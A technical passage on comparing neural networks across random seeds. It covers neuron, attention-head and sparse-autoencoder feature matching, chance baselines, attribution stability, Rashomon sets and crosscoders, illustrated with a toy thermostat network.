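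*Weight alignment* compares weights instead of activations. Git Re-Basin, in which Ainsworth and colleagues counted equivalent weight settings, includes a method for reordering the neurons in each hidden layer to bring one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs to the next, so the algorithm finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the match stops improving. It would find the swap that makes A and B identical, but no reordering would make A and C identical.

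*Model stitching* runs an input through the early layers of one network, applies a trained linear map, and passes the result to the later layers of another. If the loss hardly rises, the second network can use the first one's representation. For any room no more than ten degrees too cold, A and C stitch perfectly because C's first unit equals A's first unit, and C's second unit equals A's first minus A's second plus 10.

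| Procedure | Differences it permits | Differences it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | Order, scale, several units sharing a counterpart | A function spread over several units |
| One-to-one assignment | Order, scale | Shared counterparts, spread-out functions |
| Weight alignment | Order | Scale, layer width, any other change of weights |
| Stitching | Any linear mixing of units | Information that the later layers can't use after a linear map |

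(The first two rows assume correlation as the measure. Weight alignment forbids differences in scale because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes the numbers but not the function.)

These differences may explain some of the conflicting results in this field. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found very low similarity between networks with different initialisations, and another that stitched different models together with minimal loss. Both findings can be true, because a successful stitch shows that the information is present in a usable form, but not that matching units do the same job. For example, stitching A to C succeeds even though ablating their second units has quite different effects.

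### Why the best match flatters

Suppose a head has no real counterpart in another network, and its similarities to the 12 heads in the same layer there are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A typical candidate scores 0.5. The chance that all 12 score below some value t is t¹², which makes the average of the highest score

12 / (12 + 1) ≈ 0.92

With n candidates, the average is n/(n + 1). Searching all 144 heads of a 12-layer network would raise the average to 0.99, even though the head has no counterpart.

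The size of the effect depends on how similarities are distributed, and real similarities are neither independent nor evenly spread. For example, among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A researcher therefore has to measure the effect for the components and inputs being compared.

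Given this calculation, the control should repeat the whole search, including the step that takes the maximum, with the same inputs, measure and number of candidates, but with candidates that cannot be the true counterpart. The original score can then be compared with the control score. Using heads from an untrained copy of the architecture as candidates shows how much similarity arises without learning. Using the other heads in the original head's layer shows whether the match is specific to that head or reflects something typical of its layer.

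It also helps to choose the best match on half of the inputs and score it on the other half. If the similarities in the example were noise that changed with the inputs, the match's score would drop to 0.5. But if each pair of heads has a fixed similarity, the score stays at 0.92, so splitting the inputs can't replace the control.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues included a control of this kind when they compared neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. For each of two GPT-2 sizes, they took five networks with different seeds and correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens of text. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each neuron had that many candidate matches in each of the other four medium networks.

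For the control, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts roughly as a rotation. Each control "neuron" is then a random mixture of real neurons from one layer. The excess correlation of neuron i is

ϱᵢ = average over the other networks of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where ρ is the correlation with real neurons and ρ̄ the correlation with mixtures. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80, against 0.25 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled.

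Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed did so fairly consistently. On average, their best correlation was about 0.1 higher in the most similar network than in the least similar one. They usually had clear interpretations. For example, one activates in medical text, and another activates when the previous token contains a comma.

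This is a low number for networks that differ only in their random seed. However, the control tests whether single neurons line up better than random mixtures do. If all five networks store a feature as a direction across many neurons, they can all have the feature without any single neuron passing this test.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the method at three points in the training of five GPT-2 small networks to track when universal neurons appear and whether they stay universal. It also adds ablations. Its counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it applies the threshold to one other network at a time instead of the average over four. Other researchers have matched attention heads and SAE features instead of neurons.

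### Attention heads in 1,210 networks

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-like networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), feed-forward blocks (with or without) and optimiser (one of two). For each of the 24, they trained 50 networks with different seeds. The other two configurations are GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with each optimiser on five seeds.

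They compared heads by their attention patterns. A pattern is a table of how much attention each token pays to itself and to each earlier token. Its rows and columns stand for tokens, so they mean the same thing in every network, and there is no rotation to undo. The stability score of a head in one chosen network, the anchor, takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, flatten the head's attention table and that of a head in the same layer of a second network into lists, and take their cosine similarity.
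2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second network and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result of step 3 over all the other networks with the same configuration.

A head has a stability of 0.70 whether its best matches score 0.70 in all the other networks or 0.90 in half of them and 0.50 in the rest.

In the deeper networks, heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer network with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability in the 8- and 12-layer configurations was lowest between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper networks. When the search covered all layers, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, but middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring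 layers.

The third step takes the best match, so it needs a chance baseline, which Bali and colleagues don't report. They also measured how similar each head is, on average, to the other heads in its own layer. Early and late heads resemble their neighbours most and middle heads least, which is the same pattern as for stability. If all the heads in a layer behave alike, any of them will have a near-perfect match in the same layer of another network, whether or not the networks divide the work in the same way. The table uses invented scores to show how a chance baseline could change the conclusion.

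| | Best match in another network | Best match among the head's own neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Middle layer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The early layer is more stable by raw score, but the match identifies a particular head only in the middle layer. Bali and colleagues' measurement can't be used directly for the third column because it averages over neighbours instead of taking the best one. For a layer of 8 heads, a fair control would compare the best of the seven neighbours with the best of seven randomly chosen heads from the other network.

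Two of their smaller findings may also come partly from the score. The gap between layers was modestly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16, and a search over 16 candidates finds better matches by chance. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree on it. If two heads put all of each token's attention on a single token, and agree only for the first token, their cosine similarity is 1/5 on a 5-token prompt and 1/50 on a 50-token prompt.

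### The optimiser and the unstable heads

Switching the optimiser to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer networks with feed-forward blocks and in all the networks without them. It had almost no effect on how well the networks predicted text. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

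AdamW may make networks converge on the same heads, but it may also make heads look more similar by flattening their attention. If query weights shrink and nothing compensates, a head's attention scores move closer together and the softmax spreads its attention more evenly. Two heads with perfectly even attention have a cosine similarity of 1, even if they differ in other ways. Running the neighbour control under both optimisers would help to separate these explanations. In either case, a claim about how often a head appears should name the optimiser, since two training recipes with equal performance can differ in how often it appears.

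Bali and colleagues also ablated each head in the anchor by setting its output to zero, and measured how much worse the network became at predicting text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the head's stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, and they take this to mean that unstable heads matter more there. With only 8 heads per layer, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be unlikely to occur by chance, so the hypothesis is worth testing on more anchors. If it holds, researchers who study only the heads that recur in every network will miss some of the most important ones in deep layers.

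### What the residual stream comparison shows

Networks with unstable heads still produce similar outputs. Bali and colleagues suggest that the residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, may be more consistent than the heads, and they report that it was in every configuration. But they measured the two differently, using the cosine similarity of attention patterns for heads and centred kernel alignment (CKA) for the stream.

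CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. For each network, we make a table K of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and centre it so that its rows and columns average zero. If L is the corresponding table for the other network,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating a network's activations leaves the table unchanged, so two streams that differ only by a rotation get a perfect score. Head scores get no such allowance. The head score also requires a single head to reproduce a pattern, while CKA takes the whole stream at once and doesn't ask which components produced it.

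A CKA of 0.95 for the stream and a stability of 0.70 for heads would therefore not show that the stream is more stable, since the two scores have different scales and chance levels. A fairer comparison would apply CKA to both, using the combined output of each layer's heads, and report each score next to its value for untrained networks. It is safer to compare scores on the same measure. Changing the optimiser raised head stability in many configurations but had no major effect on the stream's CKA. This is some evidence that the two can vary separately, provided the CKA scores had room to rise.

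### The same-network baseline

Comparing a network's attention heads with themselves gives a perfect match, but two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds can learn different features. The agreement between these two SAEs is the same-network baseline. It gives a rough ceiling for agreement between networks, and the chance control gives a floor.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction.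 They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had convincing descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still depend on the seed.

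The baseline is much higher for small dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into categories. They retrained it with five seeds and matched 93.3 per cent of features on average. Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs of three sizes on a model that turns texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison.

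| Source | Network | Features in the SAE | Matched between SAE seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Reasoning model ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

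The figures aren't strictly comparable. Peng and colleagues require only the decoder directions to match, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. Peng and colleagues' largest SAE also activates 64 features per input, while the two smaller ones activate 32. Paulo and Belrose found that more active features lower agreement, so size may not explain the whole drop from 87.0 to 54.5 per cent.

Paulo and Belrose see SAE features as one useful way among several of dividing up a network's activations. Peng and colleagues explain the drop differently. They theorize that models have a true set of atomic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 73 per cent of the features in their 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger SAE, which supports a stable core. Many other features can still depend on the seed, and researchers who compare networks have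 to allow for them under either explanation.

Using the best match does not inflate the shared fraction much here. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same fraction when they used it in place of the Hungarian algorithm. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found that the two rules select nearly identical sets of features. A threshold of 0.7 is far above the 0.14 that random directions would reach. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, and the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

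### Separating network differences from tool differences

Suppose a researcher trains SAEs on two networks, X and Y, and finds that 54 per cent of X's features have a match in Y. The researcher needs at least two SAEs per network to interpret this figure. In a simple model, an SAE finds each feature of its network with probability p, independently of other SAEs. A feature from the first SAE on X therefore appears in the second with probability p, which is the same-network baseline. If Y has a fraction g of X's features, the feature appears in an SAE on Y with probability gp. Dividing the agreement between networks by the baseline gives an estimate of g.

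| Same-network baseline | Agreement between X and Y | Estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.60 |
| 55% | 33% | 0.60 |

In the first row, the tool accounts for nearly all the disagreement. In the second, the same 54 per cent suggests that Y lacks much of what X has. Congruity uses a related idea when it compares each network with altered copies of itself.

The model is crude because features are not equally easy to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The estimate of g therefore mostly describes features that the SAE finds reliably.

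The baseline also has to use the same measure as the comparison between networks. Cosine similarity between decoder directions works within one network, but two networks have unrelated coordinates, so researchers usually have to correlate the features' activations on the same texts instead. When Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models, roughly 11,000 of the about 131,000 features in each SAE (8 per cent) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7. But their seed test used decoder directions and went only up to 32,768 features, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the unmatched 92 per cent is due to the models and how much is due to the SAEs.

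Several choices in SAE training can distort the comparison:

- **Amount of data.** Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2.2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 28.9 per cent after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference's. If Y's SAE had less training than X's, the networks will look less alike than they are.
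- **Type of SAE.** In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Both networks need the same design, dictionary size and number of active features.
- **Shared seeds.** Paulo and Belrose warn that a public collection of SAEs used one seed throughout, which probably helped another team to match features between layers. SAEs on X and Y should start from different seeds, as should the two SAEs on X.

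A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several networks at once, avoids the matching step but has a seed of its own.

The same approach works for a single feature. A researcher can retrain the SAE on X many times, keep the features that reappear in at least 95 per cent of runs, and look for them in several SAEs trained on Y. If Y had such a feature and its SAEs found it just as reliably, three independent SAEs would all miss it only about once in 8,000 cases. If a feature is unstable across runs on X, its absence from Y's SAEs is hardly evidence that Y lacks it.

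Unstable features may still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions change with the seed but together fill much the same region of activation space. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it up differently in each run. If X's feature comes from such a region, Y's SAE could lack it even though Y represents the same information. One can check for this by fitting a linear map from Y's activations to the feature's activation on some texts and testing it on others. Like a successful stitch, a good fit shows only that the information is available in Y. Showing that Y uses the feature in the same way also requires ablating the fitted direction.

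## Combining attributions from many networks

A researcher who only wants to know which parts of an input matter doesn't need to match components across networks. An attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a column in a table, by how much it contributed to the network's output. If networks split a text into the same tokens, the researcher can compare their attributions token by token.

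Attributions, however, give less information about mechanisms. One simple attribution is the gradient, the change in output per unit change in an input. Thermostat instances A, B and C all have a gradient of 3 for a room two degrees too warm and −1 for a room two degrees too cold, even though C computes the penalty differently.

### When the mean describes no network

The simplest way to combine attributions is to compute them for the same input in every network, then report the mean, spread and range for each part. Suppose a network predicts heating demand from two thermometers, one in the hall and one in the kitchen, whose readings were always identical in the training data. We train 100 networks with different seeds. Half use only the hall reading, and the other half only the kitchen reading. The table shows the scores for an input where both thermometers read 1, compared with a baseline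 of 0.

| | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hall networks | 1 | 0 |
| 50 kitchen networks | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

No network gives the two thermometers equal weight, as we would expect them to judging by the mean. If the hall thermometer failed and read 0, half the predictions would fall to 0 and half wouldn't change, whereas we would expect from the mean that each would fall by half. The large spread is a reason to distrust the mean, but we can't tell from it that the networks using the hall thermometer are exactly those ignoring the kitchen one.

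Results across seeds can have two peaks, so it makes sense to look for groups before averaging. We can compute every network's attributions on many inputs, join each network's scores into one list, and cluster the networks with the most similar lists. We could then report each group's mean and its share of the networks. Here we would get two groups, with about half the networks scoring (1, 0) and the rest (0, 1). With 50 of 100 networks in a group, the 95 per cent interval for its share is roughly 40 to 60 per cent.

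Clustering algorithms return groups even when there are none. If the networks' weights on the hall were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean and range would be the same as in the table, and an algorithm set to find two groups would split the networks in the middle. A researcher should therefore form the groups on some inputs and check them on others, preferably with an intervention. If we set the hall reading to 0 and leave the kitchen's at 1, predictions should fall to 0 in one group and stay at 1 in the other.

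### Two hundred fine-tuned language models

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much attributions vary between language models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of one pretrained model, RoBERTa-base for English and CamemBERT-base for French. The seed determined the data order, which units dropout switched off at each step, and the initial weights of the final classification layer. All other weights started from the same pretrained values, so the results cover randomness in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

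From each set of 200 models, they kept a subset whose accuracy didn't differ significantly, and used only texts that every model in the subset labeled the same way. They then scored each token with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every token has a share. LRP involves no randomness, so any difference between two attributions comes from the models.

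Their measure of stability is the mean correlation with the mean explanation. If eᵢ is the list of token scores from model i, and ē₋ᵢ is the average list from the other models, then for m models

stability = (1/m) Σᵢ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

A value of 1 means that the models' scores have the same pattern, and unrelated scores would give about 0.

Loncour and colleagues compared three influences on stability:

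- **Context.** The models classified ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Stability was close to perfect. When the words of every sentence were in random order it was slightly lower, and the difference was significant for all but one of the texts compared.
- **Class.** A random word then replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability for that class was around 0.7. LRP can score only words that are present, and no word in these texts was the reason for the label.
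- **Task.** The largest difference was between sorting English abstracts into astrophysics and number theory and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while the articles require a better grasp of how words relate.

The third comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Loncour and colleagues acknowledge that the articles were in another language and more than twice as long as the abstracts. The articles also needed a different pretrained model.

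Correlations around 0.7 are hard to interpret, because models that split into two groups can produce them too. Suppose 50 of 100 models put all the relevance in a ten-word text on one word, and the other 50 put it all on another word. The mean explanation divides the relevance between the two words, and each model's correlation with the mean of the others is about 0.66, but two models from different groups have a correlation of −0.11. The models in the "James" experiment may not have split this way. Their average relevance was fairly flat, with slightly higher values at the ends of the sentence and around the replaced word. A researcher can check for a split by looking at the correlations between pairs of models, which would form two peaks if the models had split.

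### Which randomness causes the disagreement

Models trained from scratch may disagree more than these fine-tuned copies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one of the initial weights, the data order and the dropout pattern in each pool. Within each pool, they compared the highest-scoring input features of the networks with near-best accuracy. On three tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally had the fewest top features in common. On two image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. Pools with more near-best networks didn't necessarily have more disagreement among those networks.

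Many attribution methods add randomness of their own. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature joins each possible subset of the other features. The network needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the features outside the subset with values from a sample of other data rows. A different sample can change the scores.

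Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the two kinds of variation separately. They retrained the model with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then reran the explainer with different seeds on one trained model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while rerunning the explainer caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. They caution that their seeds didn't control every random choice inside the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that, for models of students on online courses, changing the model's seed changed the scores far more than changing the explainer's seed. Since either source can cause more of the variation, attributions need a same-network baseline, as sparse autoencoders do.

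The choice of measure can hide the problem. Hwang and colleagues' explanations hardly changed from run to run when measured by the ordinary distance between two lists of scores, but even a small change can reorder features with similar scores. For one transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the feature with the highest average score came first in only 70 per cent of individual explanations, although the model never changed. People usually see an explanation as a short ranked list, so it helps to report how often each feature ranks in the top three.

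### Averaging until the answer is stable

When single networks give conflicting attributions, one remedy is to average the attributions from several networks and treat the result as an explanation of the group. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested this on artificial tasks where they knew which items in a set determined the label. They trained networks on the labels alone and checked whether attention picked out the right items. Averaging attention over 20 networks with the same settings eliminated bad explanations on six of nine tasks. The share of bad explanations fell from 69 to 32 per cent on the hardest task and stayed at 5 per cent on one easier task. Haab and colleagues suspected that averaging fails where the networks disagree about which items matter, and suggested a majority vote instead. A vote would not resolve an even split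 like that of the thermometer networks, and with a split of 51 to 49 it would discard the attributions of nearly half the networks.

Training 20 networks for every explanation takes a lot of compute. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for methods that take less. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 small networks with the same settings and data order, changing only the initial weights. They call these networks the underspecification set, because the settings and data order don't determine which of them training will produce. Besides plain averaging, they tried two methods intended to reduce the number of networks that must be trained.

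*Weight perturbation* creates many copies of a network by adding small random noise to the weights or biases of one layer, then averages their outputs. Noise in the first layer improved agreement most.

*Mode connection* relies on an earlier finding that a path of nearly constant loss often connects two trained networks. If ω₁ and ω₂ are their weights, the path is

φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, for t from 0 to 1

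Training adjusts the bend θ to keep the loss low along the whole path. In practice, Ley and colleagues trained the two ends at the same time. Every value of t then gives another usable network.

The methods were tested on pairs of ensembles built from separate networks, by checking how often both ensembles gave the same top five features with the same signs. The table shows the percentages for ensembles of four trained networks, with attributions computed from a smoothed version of the gradient.

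| Dataset | Single networks | Plain average | Perturbation | Connection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 6 | 25 | 43 | 39 | 55 |
| German Credit | 1 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57 | 75 | 76 | 82 | 83 |

With ordinary gradients on the home equity data, combining averaging and connection reached about 40 per cent agreement using two trained networks, while plain averaging needed twelve to reach the same level. But with a version of SHAP on German Credit, the combination did no better than plain averaging. Both scored 27 per cent, and connection alone scored 22 per cent.

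These results are good evidence that ensembles give more repeatable explanations, but not that their members agree. Two ensembles of 20 thermometer networks each would give the hall a score near 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.11, because averages of random draws converge. Perturbing a network doesn't add independent draws. Small changes to a hall network produce more hall networks, so four perturbed networks are still a sample of four. Ley and colleagues also chose the amount of noise that maximised agreement while accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. They found that agreement could keep rising as accuracy dropped. Later studies of attribution stability, such as Loncour and colleagues', give more reason to expect disagreement between transformers, but they don't test whether these shortcuts work on transformers.

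### What the whole set of good models permits

Any sample of trained networks depends on the training recipe. One can instead consider every accurate model in a given class, whether or not training would find it. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with how much a single model f relies on a variable. Let e_orig(f) be its expected loss, and e_switch(f) its expected loss after replacing the variable's value in each row with one from an unrelated row. The model reliance is

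MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A value of 1 means that scrambling the variable makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Given a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε }

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) in this set. If even the highest value is near 1, no good model in the class needs the variable. If the lowest value is large, every good model depends on it.

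For the thermometers, let F contain the models a × hall + (1 − a) × kitchen with a between 0 and 1. They all make the same predictions because the readings are identical. If the temperature has variance 1 and heating demand equals the temperature plus noise of variance 1, reliance on the hall thermometer under squared loss is 1 + 2a². Model class reliance therefore runs from 1 to 3, and neither thermometer is indispensable. The range depends heavily on the class. If we allow any value of a, F also includes the model 5 × hall − 4 × kitchen, which has a reliance of 51, although training may never produce it.

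The range also covers good models that nobody has examined. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending in the United States. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

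A range doesn't show whether most good models are near the top or the bottom, and small changes in the data can change it. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a dataset of 124 observations 500 times. Some resamples had ten good models and others had more than ten thousand. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance.

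They replace the range with a distribution. Let D_b be a resample of the data, R_b its Rashomon set and φⱼ(f, D_b) the importance of variable j to model f. The Rashomon importance distribution gives, for every value k, the expected share of good models in which the importance is at most k:

RIDⱼ(k) = E_b[ |{ f in R_b : φⱼ(f, D_b) ≤ k }| / |R_b| ]

Suppose one resample has 10 good models and another has 1,000, and that 4 of the first set and 100 of the second give the variable zero or negative importance. The shares are 0.4 and 0.1, and the estimate at k = 0 is their average, 0.25, because each resample counts equally however many good models it has. By Donnelly and colleagues' bound, 738 resamples are enough to estimate the value at a given k to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

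One study used small decision trees to find genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. One little-studied gene had a 78 per cent probability of having an importance above zero. Its model class reliance range included zero in 96 per cent of resamples, so that range alone usually would not have shown whether the gene mattered at all.

Neither method is ready for neural networks. Donnelly and colleagues' method requires finding the whole Rashomon set, which was possible for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models when they wrote. Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. A researcher can train 100 networks and report the lowest and highest reliance among the good ones, but the full range may be much wider. The share of the Rashomon set that has a property also doesn't predict how often training will produce models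 with that property. If we weight all values of *a* equally, only 10 per cent of the thermometer models give the hall a weight of 0.1 or less, whereas half of the trained networks ignore it.

### What the combined attribution explains

A mean attribution explains the prediction of an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. For gradients, and for exact Shapley values with the same background data, this follows from linearity. If f̄ is the average of n networks f₁ to fₙ, then

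φ(f̄) = (1/n) Σₖ φ(fₖ)

The score of 0.5 for each thermometer is therefore correct for the ensemble, whose prediction falls by half when the hall reading drops to 0. The equation fails for nonlinear measures. For example, the ensemble's model reliance on the hall thermometer is 1.5, but its members' values of 3 and 1 average 2. Averages of ranks or absolute scores don't describe the ensemble either.

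To explain a training recipe, a researcher needs the distribution of attributions across seeds, including any groups within it and the share of networks in each. Filtering the networks or texts changes what that distribution covers. Loncour and colleagues' results, for example, apply to models of equivalent accuracy on texts where they all agree, and attributions could be less stable on disputed texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes explaining every network that a recipe can produce with the same library of concepts, the same baseline for a concept's absence and the same way of adding up contributions. This would make scores easier to compare across runs, but a hall network and a kitchen network could still have different scores.

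Donnelly and colleagues can link their distribution to the process that generated the data only if models that match that process's loss also match its variable importance. The thermometer example violates this condition. Even if only the hall temperature drives heating demand, a network that uses the kitchen thermometer has exactly the same loss as one that uses the hall thermometer. Training more networks on the same data can't settle which thermometer matters. We would need readings from days when the two disagree.

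None of these summaries replaces the attribution for a particular network. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant needs to know which features that model relied on. The distribution of attributions across seeds can also show whether a retrained model would probably have relied on the same features.

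## Learning one set of features for several networks

The features of separately trained SAEs have no built-in correspondence. Like neurons and heads, they have no fixed order, and the feature directions of two networks lie in unrelated coordinates. If the residual streams differ in width, the directions also have different numbers of entries. Features can be matched after both dictionaries are trained, but a joint dictionary has a correspondence from the start because it describes each token with a single list of feature activations and gives every feature one direction per network.

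### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a joint dictionary called the crosscoder. Let a_X and a_Y be the activations of networks X and Y on the same token. An encoder for each network contributes to one shared list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(E_X a_X + E_Y a_Y + b)

and a decoder for each network turns that list back into activations:

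â_X = D_X f + c_X  and  â_Y = D_Y f + c_Y

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero,

L = ‖a_X − â_X‖² + ‖a_Y − â_Y‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,X‖ + ‖dᵢ,Y‖)

where dᵢ,X is the direction that feature i adds to X's reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the two networks. If a feature has a direction of length 1 in X, giving it a direction of length 0.1 in Y raises the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty were instead the length of both directions joined into one vector, it would rise by only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak directions all the way to zero, which leaves features that belong to only one network. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version doesn't produce such features.

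Researchers usually classify features by their relative decoder norm,

R = ‖dᵢ,X‖ / (‖dᵢ,X‖ + ‖dᵢ,Y‖)

which is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 or 0 for an exclusive one. Thermostat instances A and C show how this works. Within ten degrees of the target, two features are enough to reconstruct both networks exactly: how far the room is above the target and how far below. (C also needs a constant offset of 10 on its second unit.) To get an exclusive feature, suppose A has a third hidden unit that records whether it is night, and C has nothing like it.

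| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too warm | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 / (1 + 1.41) = 0.41 |
| Too cold | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| Night | (0, 0, 2) | (0.06, 0.08) | 2 / (2 + 0.1) = 0.95 |

"Too cold" is perfectly shared by this measure, although C has no unit for cold rooms. Removing the feature from the activations also has the same effect in A and C, lowering the penalty for a room two degrees too cold from 2 to 0. This has to happen because the two networks give the same penalties and only a weighted sum comes after the hidden layer. Like a successful stitch, a shared feature is therefore evidence about what two networks represent, not how they compute it. The match also fails in extreme cold, where A and C diverge.

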